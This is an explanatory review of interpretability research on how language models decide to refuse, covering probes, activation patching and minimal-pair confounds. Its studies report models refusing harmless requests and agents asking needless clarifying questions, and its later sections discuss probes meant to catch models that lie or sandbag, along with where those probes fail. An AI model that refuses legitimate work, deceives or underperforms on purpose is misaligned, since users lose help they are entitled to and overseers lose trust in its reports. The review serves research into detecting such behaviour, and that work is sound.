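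Refusals are more stable than their wording. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding, the share of samples that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2, but the share that didn't refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. When the model didn't open with "I'm sorry", it usually wrote something like "I would advise against" and still declined. So these refusals don't depend on a particular first word. Most of the alternative openings were disapproving, though, so these results give little evidence of what the model would do after an opening such as "Sure".

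Howard and colleagues also argue that the refusal forms before its wording. They converted Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states during the reply into word scores at each layer, and found that "sorry" first became the top-scoring word at layer 22 or 23 of 28. Their probe for this model also reads layer 22, so the comparison doesn't suggest that the refusal forms at an earlier layer than the word. The probe does read an earlier token, since "sorry" is the third token of the reply. Howard and colleagues note that the word scores don't identify the point at which the model decides.

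### Could the probe be reading harmfulness?

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A probe that only recognised harmful requests would therefore predict refusals well, even if the hidden state contained nothing about what the model would do. Arditi and colleagues' direction is ambiguous in the same way, because they computed it from harmful and harmless instructions, not from refused and answered ones.

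The obvious check is to test the probe on harmful prompts alone, some refused and some answered. Howard and colleagues don't report this test. They train a readout on harmful prompts only, but it predicts the category of harm, such as violence or privacy, rather than whether the model refuses.

On a separate set of 2,000 prompts from the same source, the models refused 74% to 88% of the harmful prompts and 6% to 15% of the benign ones. If the same rates held for the probe's test prompts, a classifier that used only the harmful or benign label would predict refusals with an AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.90, much lower than the probes achieved.

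We can also work out how badly a probe could be doing within the harmful prompts. Suppose w is the share of refusal–answer pairs in which both prompts are harmful. Even if the probe made all its mistakes on those pairs,

AUC within harmful prompts ≥ 1 − (1 − overall AUC) / w.

For Qwen3.8-27B, about 92% of refusals and 11% of answers were to harmful prompts, so w is about 0.10. The overall AUC was 0.993, so the AUC within harmful prompts must be at least 1 − 0.007/0.10, or about 0.93. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 0.98. These bounds assume that the two sets of prompts are alike, but they make it unlikely that the probes had learned only to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones.

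A probe could still predict refusals well among harmful prompts by measuring how harmful a request is, or what kind of harm it involves. If a model refuses every request above some level of perceived harm, a probe that measures perceived harm will predict its refusals perfectly, even among harmful prompts. The kind of harm is also easy to detect from the wording. Howard and colleagues' readout distinguished the ten categories with an average AUC of 0.90 at the first layer, compared with 0.94 at the best one. To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need requests that the model perceives as harmful but answers, or perceives as harmless but refuses.

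### Harmless requests that models refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, along with the usual harmful ones that it refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They then compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing markers.

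At each position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's states for harmful instructions it refused and, separately, for harmless ones it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the states for harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful instructions were closer to the harmful average, and the refused harmless ones were closer to the harmless average. At the last prompt token the pattern reversed, and the states grouped by whether the model would refuse.

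This is the best evidence that the hidden state at the pre-response position contains information about refusal beyond harmfulness. A detector of alarming words couldn't easily produce both patterns, because harmless requests that a model refuses probably sound dangerous, yet at the end of the instruction they were closer to the ordinary harmless ones. Refusal accounts for more of the grouping at the last prompt token, though harmfulness may still be represented there.

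Howard and colleagues' data also suggest that harmfulness remains readable at the last prompt token. One method they tested, a probe for harmful prompts at that token, flagged between 61% and 77% of the requests that the models had answered in a test set that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. Their own probe, trained on refusals and set to a much stricter threshold, wrongly flagged at most about 2%. The different thresholds make the comparison uneven, but a probe for harmfulness is clearly a poor substitute for a probe for refusal.

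Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found a different pattern in mistaken refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, they gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks that involved alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?". The hidden states of the requests it refused stayed close to those of answered requests for the same task, instead of moving towards those of refused harmful requests. The direction from answered to mistakenly refused requests overlapped only partly with the direction for refusals of harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 (1 would mean the same direction).

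This result can be true alongside the grouping that Zhao and colleagues found at the last prompt token, although the two seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues checked only which of two averages a hidden state was nearer to, and a partial shift towards the refusals could change that. In Maskey and colleagues' data, the hidden states differed much more between tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, than between refusals and answers. A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts therefore captures only part of what distinguishes a mistaken refusal from an answer.

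Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe to tell mistaken refusals from justified ones, and it was almost perfect from the first layer. They warn that the probe may have relied on differences in wording, since the two groups of prompts came from different datasets.

Later papers still use the term "refusal direction" in the older way. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes it from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts at the last token. *HARC* (2026) follows Zhao and colleagues in taking a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens after it, but it contrasts harmful with harmless prompts at both positions. If the later position contains information about both harmfulness and refusal, a direction computed this way will mix the two.

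### Declining to answer, or writing "No"

Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions by steering. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so the directions couldn't be distinguished by this test alone. Zhao and colleagues report that the directions were quite different, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction triggers a refusal without changing that judgement.

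The evidence for the harmfulness direction is good. In this task, the direction pushed the model towards "Certainly", the opposite of how a refusal would begin, so it can't simply be promoting refusal words. The cake example is less informative about the refusal direction than the bomb example, because the model's answer about the cake was already "No". When asked about a request to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". Taken literally, the new answer meant that making a bomb could not cause harm. The refusal direction seems to have promoted the word "No" regardless of what it meant in context.

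In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' own summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that it may work by directly eliciting words associated with refusal. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all or just produce those words.

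If the second possibility is right, the hidden state at the pre-response position may make certain opening words very likely without encoding a decision to withhold the answer. The model would still refuse, because a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but I" almost always continues as a refusal.

### Refusal scores that fall at the end of reasoning

In reasoning models, the boundary before the answer comes after the chain of thought. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked refusal up to that point. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They call the probe's output the refusal score.

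When models with weak safety training received harmful requests, the score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens. These template tokens close the chain of thought and are the same in every response. Models that refused more reliably, such as Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models recognise the harmful request and intend to refuse, but something suppresses the intention just before they answer.

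The drop in the score seems to affect behaviour. When Yin and colleagues weakened a small set of attention heads that lowered the score at those tokens, the models refused more often. When they cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models again refused more often. So some of these models seem inclined to refuse at first and to become less so as they reason, which is hard to reconcile with a decision fixed at the end of the prompt.

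The high score earlier in the reasoning is weaker evidence of an intention to refuse. All the refusals in the probe's training data were replies to harmful requests, and all the normal replies came from ordinary conversations, so the probe could have learned to detect harmful subject matter. That subject matter is present throughout the reasoning whether or not the model will comply. Yin and colleagues also trained the probe only on the final token of each training text, which makes its scores in the middle of a chain of thought less trustworthy than those at the end.

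Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation for the drop. They found that at the end of the user's text, the model's states grouped by whether the request was harmful, and that after the template tokens they grouped by whether the model would refuse. If the same happens at the end of the reasoning, the score would stay high while the model was writing about a harmful subject and fall at the closing template tokens, where the state reflects what the model is about to do. The models may then never have intended to refuse. A probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, could test this.

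### Models that forecast their own refusals

If a request determines whether a model will refuse, the model might be able to predict this beforehand. Gondil (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* with 300 requests, each in three wordings. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation with no record of the prediction.

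| Model | Correct forecasts | When it refused a minority of the wordings | When it refused a majority of the wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The last two columns cover requests with mixed outcomes and leave out those that a model nearly always answered or nearly always refused.

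The overall accuracy is high, but predicting refusals from the level of harm alone would be about as accurate. Gondil gives refusal rates of 0.3% for borderline requests and 57% for likely harmful ones. If we assume that the models answered nearly everything at the two safest levels and refused nearly everything at the most harmful one, predicting a refusal for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time. Only the two Claude models matched or beat that. The forecasts could therefore come from judging how harmful a request is, without any special access to a decision.

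A model that made the same forecast for all three wordings of a request with mixed outcomes would be right at most two times out of three. The Claude models did somewhat better than that, GPT-5.2 did about as well, and Llama did worse on one of the two groups. With three replies per request, the refusal rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the experiment could hardly have found requests with a rate near one half. Gondil's report that there were almost none is therefore weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous.

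The mistakes fit the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Sonnet 4 made 63 wrong forecasts, and in 60 of them it predicted a refusal and then answered the request. Its errors were most frequent on likely harmful requests. It seems to have classified these requests as risky and predicted refusals, but its actual threshold for refusing was higher. GPT-5.2's errors were more evenly split, with 45 predicted refusals that didn't happen and 55 refusals it failed to predict.

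## Patching a single position and measuring what passes through it

Activation patching can change only the last prompt token's position and leave the rest of the prompt as it was. If researchers also sample many replies, they can measure how much of a prompt's effect passes through that position. Steering many positions at once, or steering only during writing as Cox and colleagues did, can't show whether the last prompt token controls what a model does.

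### How the patch works

Suppose a chat model usually explains how to open the lock on "my own shed" but usually refuses when the user writes "my neighbour's shed". To find out how much of that difference passes through the last prompt token, a researcher would:

1. run the model on the neighbour prompt and save the last token's hidden state after some layer ℓ
2. run the model on the own-shed prompt up to layer ℓ, and overwrite the last token's hidden state with the saved one
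3. let the layers above ℓ compute as usual, then sample a reply
4. repeat this for many rollouts, with and without the patch, and count the refusals

The patch doesn't change the hidden states at earlier positions, so the rest of the prompt is still about the user's own shed. The layers above ℓ attend to those earlier positions and may partly undo the patch, and the reply can still draw on those positions.

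The effect of the patch depends on the layer ℓ. Before the first layer, the two prompts have identical vectors at the last token, so a patch there does nothing. The difference between the vectors builds up over the layers, so researchers usually repeat the patch at many of them.

### Total, indirect and direct effects

Write R(x, h) for the probability that the model refuses when it processes prompt x with hidden state h at the last prompt token. Let x₀ and h₀ come from the own-shed prompt, and x₁ and h₁ from the neighbour prompt. Causal mediation defines three effects:

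total effect = R(x₁, h₁) − R(x₀, h₀)

indirect effect = R(x₀, h₁) − R(x₀, h₀)

direct effect = R(x₁, h₀) − R(x₀, h₀)

The indirect effect is the change in behaviour that the patch causes by itself. The direct effect is the change that the new prompt causes when the last token keeps its old state, so this effect has to pass through other positions.

R is a probability over rollouts, so one greedy reply per condition is a poor estimate of it. A patch might raise the refusal rate from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the greedy reply, while a smaller rise, from 0.45 to 0.55, might turn that reply from help into a refusal.

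The following numbers are invented:

| Prompt | State at the last prompt token | Opening words of the reply | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own shed | Own shed | Free | 0.1 |
| Neighbour's shed | Neighbour's shed | Free | 0.9 |
| Own shed | Neighbour's shed | Free | 0.7 |
| Neighbour's shed | Own shed | Free | 0.4 |
| Own shed | Neighbour's shed | Taken from unpatched replies | 0.2 |

The total effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The indirect effect is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the patch alone reproduces three quarters of the total effect. With 100 rollouts per condition, the standard error of the indirect effect is about 0.05.

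The direct effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The indirect and direct effects add up to 0.9, which is more than the total effect, because either route alone is enough to produce some of the refusals. Estimating the direct effect by subtracting the indirect effect from the total would give 0.2, which underestimates what the other positions can do.

The last row of the table shows how much of the patch's effect on refusals passes through the opening words of the reply. The researcher takes the first few words of each unpatched reply to the own-shed prompt, makes the patched model begin with them, and lets it continue. Without the patch, the refusal rate with these openings is 0.1, the same as when the model writes freely, because the openings are its own. With the patch, the rate is 0.2. Fixing the opening therefore cuts the effect of the patch from 0.6 to 0.1, so about five sixths of the effect passed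 through the opening words.

The model uses the state at the end of the prompt mainly to choose how the reply begins. That state doesn't fix the refusal, because a different opening usually prevents it. It's also worth running the reverse test, which gives the unpatched model the openings that the patched model wrote. If it refuses about 60% of the time, the openings are enough to cause the refusals by themselves. If it refuses only 20% of the time, they matter mostly in combination with the patched state.

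### A patch at the last layer only swaps the next word

A reply token gets information from earlier positions through the attention step in each layer, which works on the hidden states that the layer below produced. No layer follows the last one, so no later token can read a state patched in there. The patched state sets the probabilities for the first token of the reply, y, and has no further influence:

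R(x₀, h₁) = sum over y of P(y | x₁) · P(refusal | x₀, y)

Such a patch can still have a large effect. If the neighbour prompt makes "I'm" a likely first word, and replies that begin with "I'm" usually continue with "sorry", the patch will produce many refusals. But the researcher could have got the same result by typing "I'm" at the start of the reply.

In Ding and Zhang's study of counterintuitive stories, patching corrected 24 of a Qwen model's 42 wrong answers (57%). The donor state came from a common-sense question, and they take the result as evidence that this state carries information about cause and effect. However, they patched the output of the last layer, and the answer was the next word, so the model must have given each question the answer it had given to the donor question. Since all the donor answers were correct, the patch corrected an answer whenever the two questions happened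 to have the same correct answer.

As a control, putting a question's own state back corrected nothing, which confirms that the patching software didn't disturb the model. Patching in a state from a randomly chosen question corrected 13 answers. All 42 answers were wrong to begin with, so any intervention that turned a "Yes" into a "No", or the reverse, counted as a correction. The fair comparison for the 24 corrections is therefore 13, not 0. Adding only the average difference between the donor states and the original ones corrected 8, fewer than the random donors did.

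### States taken from written reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched in states from the model's own written reasoning. They used 1,319 school maths problems and gave the model two prompts for each, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for only the final number. They replaced the hidden state of the last token in the answer-only prompt with that of a single token from the reasoning, at the same layer, and then let the model reply. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning, at every second layer and the last one.

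With the answer-only prompt and no patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems and Qwen 2.5 7B solved 19.8%. For more than 99% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. These included nearly all the problems where Llama's written reasoning had led to a wrong answer.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a problem with 170 tokens of reasoning and 16 patched layers allows about 2,700 attempts. Single patches succeeded much less often, 18% to 33% of the time in Llama, depending on the layer.

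The patched Llama model got the answer right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning and 51.8% when it wrote mostly equations. When it gave only a number, it was right 10.8% of the time, hardly more often than without a patch. So the patched states seldom supplied the answer. They mostly led the model to work the problem out despite the instruction not to, using the problem text in the rest of the prompt. Consistent with this, states from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time and those from the last quarter 22.0%, although the model has usually computed more of the solution by the end.

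Some patches only supplied the first word of the reply. That is all a patch can do at the last layer, where Qwen's success rate was highest (35.3%). One of the printed examples is a last-layer patch in Llama, on a problem about a man who buys, repairs and resells a house. The original reasoning ended with a profit of $120,000. The patched reply began with "increases" instead of a number, then calculated the new value of the house and reached the correct profit of $70,000.

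Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single reasoning state can contain enough information to solve the task. As a control, they replaced successful states with random vectors of the same length, and the model still answered correctly 20.7% of the time. Most of the successes therefore depended on what the state contained, but in many cases the state may have provided little more than a suitable way to begin. Patching in states from the model's reasoning about a different problem would help to distinguish that from information needed to solve the problem.

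A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used such patches to build a separate direction for each question in 25 tasks. It averaged the reasoning states whose patches had led to the right answer (c⁺) and those whose patches had not (c⁻). It then rotated the state at the last prompt token, once, to point along

c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻.

Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Both models were more accurate this way than with full written reasoning (69% and 77%), and their replies averaged only 19 tokens.

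But building these directions requires knowing the correct answers, because the answers determine which patches count as successful. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", sorting states by success is nearly the same as sorting them by whether they make the model output "yes". A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement (46% and 50%), and neither did trying to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone. The experiment shows that a person who knows the answer can get the model to produce it by changing one hidden state, but it is not evidence that the state contained the answer before the change.

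### Changing one coordinate

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) changed much less than a whole hidden state. They studied agents that ask needless questions. Each prompt contained an instruction, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. The model had to reply with either an action or a question. Every instruction appeared in two prompts, one with a list that made the user's request clear and one with a list that left it ambiguous. Four of the five models they analysed responded to 84% to 90% of the clear requests with a question, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so for 36%.

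They trained a probe at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would ask or act, and scaled its weights to get a direction d of length 1. The number d·h gives a state's position along that direction. They replaced this number with a chosen value c and left the rest of the state unchanged:

h ← h + (c − d·h) d

The weaker of two doses set c to the average position of clear requests on which the model had acted. The stronger dose set c past that average by the gap between the averages for asking and acting. The researchers chose the layer on training examples, then ran a single test on new requests where the model had asked a needless question. The table gives the share of these requests on which the model then acted instead of asking.

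| Model | Layer | Stronger dose | Weaker dose | Random direction, weaker dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 of 26 | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

Zavattari and colleagues found that random directions never flipped more than 1 decision in 74, even at the other layers they tested. But they ran the random directions only at the weaker dose, so comparing those results with the 72–100% from the stronger dose is misleading. At the weaker dose, the probe's direction flipped 12–20% of decisions in four of the models, while random directions flipped almost none. Even this comparison is biased towards the probe's direction, because the averages for asking and acting nearly coincide along a random direction,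 so the same procedure barely moves the state.

A more demanding control used a direction computed from the difference between telling the model always to ask and telling it never to ask. At the weaker dose, this direction flipped 5 of Qwen's 74 decisions, compared with 15 for the probe's direction. In Gemma, it flipped all 76, compared with 9 for the probe's. So the probe's direction is not the most influential one in Gemma, even though the probe predicts the decision almost perfectly.

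Here, a change of one or two times the natural gap at a single token was enough to flip the decision, far less than Esakkiraja and colleagues needed to change tool calls. The task explains much of the difference, because these models didn't reason first and the opening word of the reply ("ASK" or "ACTION") was the decision. Zavattari and colleagues scored the flips on that word alone, then checked them by generating full replies from Qwen and Gemma. Qwen acted on the correct item 95% of the time, so the change usually led to a sensible action as well as a different first word.

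The probe could also predict the decision at layers where intervening did not change it. In Qwen, the stronger dose flipped none of the decisions at layers 12 and 20, but it flipped 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28.

Zavattari and colleagues put little weight on the probe scores themselves. A classifier that used only word counts and simple facts about the list predicted Qwen's greedy decisions with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99. The probes reached 0.997 or more in every model. As another check, they probed for ambiguity at the end of the instruction, where the paired prompts have not yet diverged. The hidden states of the two prompts must be identical there, so a probe that could tell them apart would have revealed a bug. (A related check, that different prompts produce different states at the last token, did reveal one in their first version of OLMo-3.)

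The results apply to a selected group of models. Zavattari and colleagues considered thirteen families and kept five, because the method needs a model that sometimes asks about clear requests and sometimes acts on them. Of the other eight, three always asked, two almost never asked, and three couldn't keep to the reply format.

They also trained a probe to read whether the request was ambiguous, and they call what it reads the model's belief. In every family except Phi-4, the probe read clear requests as clear even when the model asked about them. They conclude that the belief has no effect on the decision in these four families, but they tested it in both directions only in Qwen and Gemma. Moving the belief towards "clear" removed at most 1 of Qwen's 74 needless questions and none of Gemma's 76. Moving it towards "ambiguous" when the model would have acted produced no questions in 13 cases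 for Qwen and one question in 12 cases for Gemma. These are too few cases to rule out a modest effect.

The small total effect helps to explain this result. Qwen asked for clarification on roughly 84% of the clear requests and 93% of the ambiguous ones. Ambiguity therefore raised that rate by only about nine percentage points, which left little effect for any hidden state to pass on. Phi-4 asked about clear requests much less often, and when it did, they were mainly ones that the probe scored as less clear.

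### Rhymes and the end of a line

A refusal or a needless question usually shows in the first words of a reply, but the rhyme in a couplet comes at the end of the second line. An early hidden state that controls the rhyme must therefore affect more than the next word.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families complete couplets. One prompt ended with "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a line break, which a model might follow with a line ending in "night". On average, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, linear probes at the line break predicted the rhyme far better than similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. The line-break probes also did better than probes at the first tokens of the second line, which are closer to the rhyme.

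Ma and Rui then paired prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the state at the line break in the "fright" prompt with the one from the "fear" prompt and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The rate at the best layer was 0.63 in Gemma-3-27B (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78) and stayed close to zero in the other thirteen models.

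The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 rollouts each. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. But patching every layer at the line break gave 0.67, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of 62 layers. Steering the same position with the average differences between ten groups of rhymes, multiplied by 1.5, redirected 85% to 95% of rhymes.

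The patch also changed more than the next word. Both printed prompts in a pair already include the same first two or three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the line break is actually a few tokens before the end of the prompt. With the patch, one line read "and hoped that someone would appear". This is like holding the opening words fixed in the shed example, except that here much of the effect remained.

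In the other models, the rhyme may still depend on information elsewhere in the prompt, despite the near-zero rates. In Qwen3-32B, patching the line break at every layer changed the rhyme only 1% of the time, but patching the last word of the first line changed it 76% of the time. The rhyme did depend on that word, but the model could read it directly when producing the rhyme, without going through the line break. A failed patch at one position leaves the original information at every other prompt position, and the model can attend to all of them as it writes the reply. It doesn't even show that the patched position plays no part, since the original information elsewhere may outweigh it.

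In Gemma-3-27B, the last word of the first line had the most influence in the lower layers, and the line break took over at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, which carried enough information from the word to the line break to change the rhyme 57% of the time. Three of them attend almost exclusively to that word. The state at the line break may therefore contain little more than a copy of the word or its sound, and such a copy could change the rhyme even if the model had not yet chosen a rhyming word.

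The line break also matters in an open model much smaller than Gemma-3-27B. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2, a feature that responds to words rhyming with "light" was also active at the line break after the first line, but not at the one after the second, where the model has no rhyme to prepare.

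*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a model selects a specific rhyming word. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit". Neither word was in the prompt, so these features can't be copies of a prompt word. But since both candidates were active at the line break, the model seems to have narrowed its options without yet settling on one.

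If a model plans its rhyme, the plan should affect the words that lead up to the rhyming word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this by steering features for rhyming words and measuring how soon the new line departed from the original. Steering made the lines diverge sooner than random sampling would in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

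Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this expectation into a definition. They count a model as planning a later word if an earlier hidden state contains a feature that promotes the word, and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way, and removes the word from the output. They gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which finished it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the definition. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme. (The definition would miss a plan that changed only the final word.)

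The same small model did meet the definition on some programming tasks. One program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Nainani and colleagues suppressed features that promoted "1" several tokens before the model needed it. The model then closed a bracket where it would have written a comma, never wrote the "1", and failed the test. They interpret this as planning. But the earliest of these features was at the word "sorted" in the lowest layer, where a hidden state mostly represents the word itself. Suppressing it may have damaged the model's representation of "sorted" instead of removing a plan.

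## How minimal pairs confuse a changed word with an intention

A patch at the last prompt token can show that the state there affects a refusal, but not which part of the state is responsible. The own-shed and neighbour's-shed prompts are a *minimal pair*, two prompts that are identical except for one word or a short phrase. Researchers use minimal pairs so that any difference between the hidden states must come from the changed wording. That difference may reflect the model's decision, but the state at the end of the prompt can also contain a trace of the changed word, even if the model hasn't decided anything. Mistaking such a trace for an intention is the *token-identity confound*.

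### When the word and the decision change together

Let w = 1 for a prompt that contains "neighbour's" and w = 0 for one that contains "own". Let d = 1 if the model has already decided to refuse by the end of the prompt, and d = 0 if it has not. In the simplest case, each adds something to the hidden state:

h = c + a·w + b·d + noise

The vector c is what the prompts have in common, a is the trace of the word, and b is the trace of the decision. If the model decides to refuse every "neighbour's" prompt and no "own" prompt, w and d are always equal, and the equation becomes

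h = c + (a + b)·w + noise.

Subtracting the average "own" state from the average "neighbour's" state gives a + b. More pairs, about bicycles or lockers, would make the estimate of a + b more precise, but would not show how much of it is a and how much is b. A probe could reach an AUC of 1 even if b were zero and the state contained no trace of a decision.

Sampling many replies doesn't help either, because all the rollouts of a prompt start from the same hidden state.

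To estimate b, a researcher needs prompts in which the word and the decision come apart, and a few of them don't go far. If w and d each equal 1 half the time and agree on 95% of prompts, their correlation ρ is 0.9. The variance of the estimate of b is then 1/(1 − ρ²), or about five, times what it would be if w and d varied independently, so the researcher needs about five times as many prompts. As ρ approaches 1, that number grows without limit. (Crossed designs, which combine each wording with each decision, avoid the problem.)

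### Why an identical last token doesn't help

The last prompt token is usually the same in both prompts, so it may seem that a probe there can't be reading the changed word. But each attention head adds a weighted sum over the positions j of the prompt to the last token's state:

sum over j of αⱼ · M·hⱼ

Here αⱼ is the weight the head gives to position j, and M is a matrix that is the same for every prompt. At the position of "neighbour's", hⱼ depends heavily on that word, so even a small weight carries some trace of the word to the last position. Because M is fixed, this trace tends to point in a similar direction across prompts, and a probe trained on some prompts can detect it in others.

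Patching the whole state doesn't separate the word from the decision, because it moves both. Suppose the later layers refuse more readily when the state moves along some direction r. The patch then changes the tendency to refuse by

r·(a + b) = r·a + r·b,

and the researcher observes only the total. A layer above the patch could read "neighbour's" from its trace and produce the refusal from that. The patch would work even though the model had not decided anything at the patched layer.

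In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) gave five small models prompts that redefine a familiar word as its opposite, such as "small" as "big", and then ask about the word. A neutral version used a word with weak associations in both places. The familiar word weakened the models' preference for the right answer, and copying states from the neutral prompt at three positions (the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question) restored nearly all of what was lost. Wang notes that an early patch at a position where the words differ comes close to replacing the word itself.

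The new meaning is the same word in both prompts, so a patch at that position can't work by changing the word there. When Wang patched only that position with a state from a different item, recovery fell in every case tested, so the original state must have contained something specific to its own prompt. The last prompt token is also the same in both prompts, but the prompt-specific part of its state may still be a copy of the word that changed.

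### Instructions to be honest or deceptive

Many deception probes are trained on minimal pairs. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They then supplied the same factual statement as the model's reply to both instructions, and trained a probe to tell from the hidden states during that reply which instruction the model had been given. They left out the reply's last five tokens so that the probe couldn't use whether the statement turned out to be true.

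Every remaining token still comes after either "honest" or "deceptive", and attention can carry information about that word forward. The researchers also wrote the model's reply, so the model never chose whether to deceive, and the probe learned to predict the instruction rather than anything the model did.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that such pairs nevertheless capture an intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and the facts for 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. They argue that this is because new facts change only the content of a reply, while a new instruction changes the kind of deception the model intends.

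Changing the instruction also changes its words. A probe that detected only a trace of those words would show the same pattern, because the facts are the same on both sides of every pair and give no clue to the label. The 70.6% result therefore can't distinguish an intention from a trace of the changed words.

The probes' performance on other data is better evidence. Natarajan and colleagues tested them on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies written by the model itself. The probe from the "honest person" pair had an average AUC of 0.689, so it is unlikely to detect only the exact words of its training prompts. But its AUC ranged from 0.374 on questions from MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, to 0.984 in a game where the prompt instructs the model to lie. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. We would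 expect roughly this contrast if the probe responded more to instructions about lying than to the model's own choice to lie.

The probe also flagged harmless fiction. In one MASK scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about faulty software as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A simpler possibility is that the probe responds to the prompt's suggestion to omit or play down information.

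The researchers also trained probes on seven pairs of instructions about behaviours that aren't deceptive, such as joking or admitting ignorance. The scores of these probes clustered separately from those of the deception probes, so the deception probes detect something more specific than a change of instruction. But they could be detecting the topic of deception, which their instructions mention, rather than an intention to deceive.

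Studies of deliberate underperformance (*sandbagging*) have the same problem if they compare prompts such as "Do your best" and "Get this wrong on purpose". A model may represent that the user wants a wrong answer but still give the right one. A probe trained on the two prompts would label that reply as sandbagging. The "honest person" probe did little better than chance on a sandbagging dataset, with an AUC of 0.518, and the best of the more specific deception probes reached 0.657.

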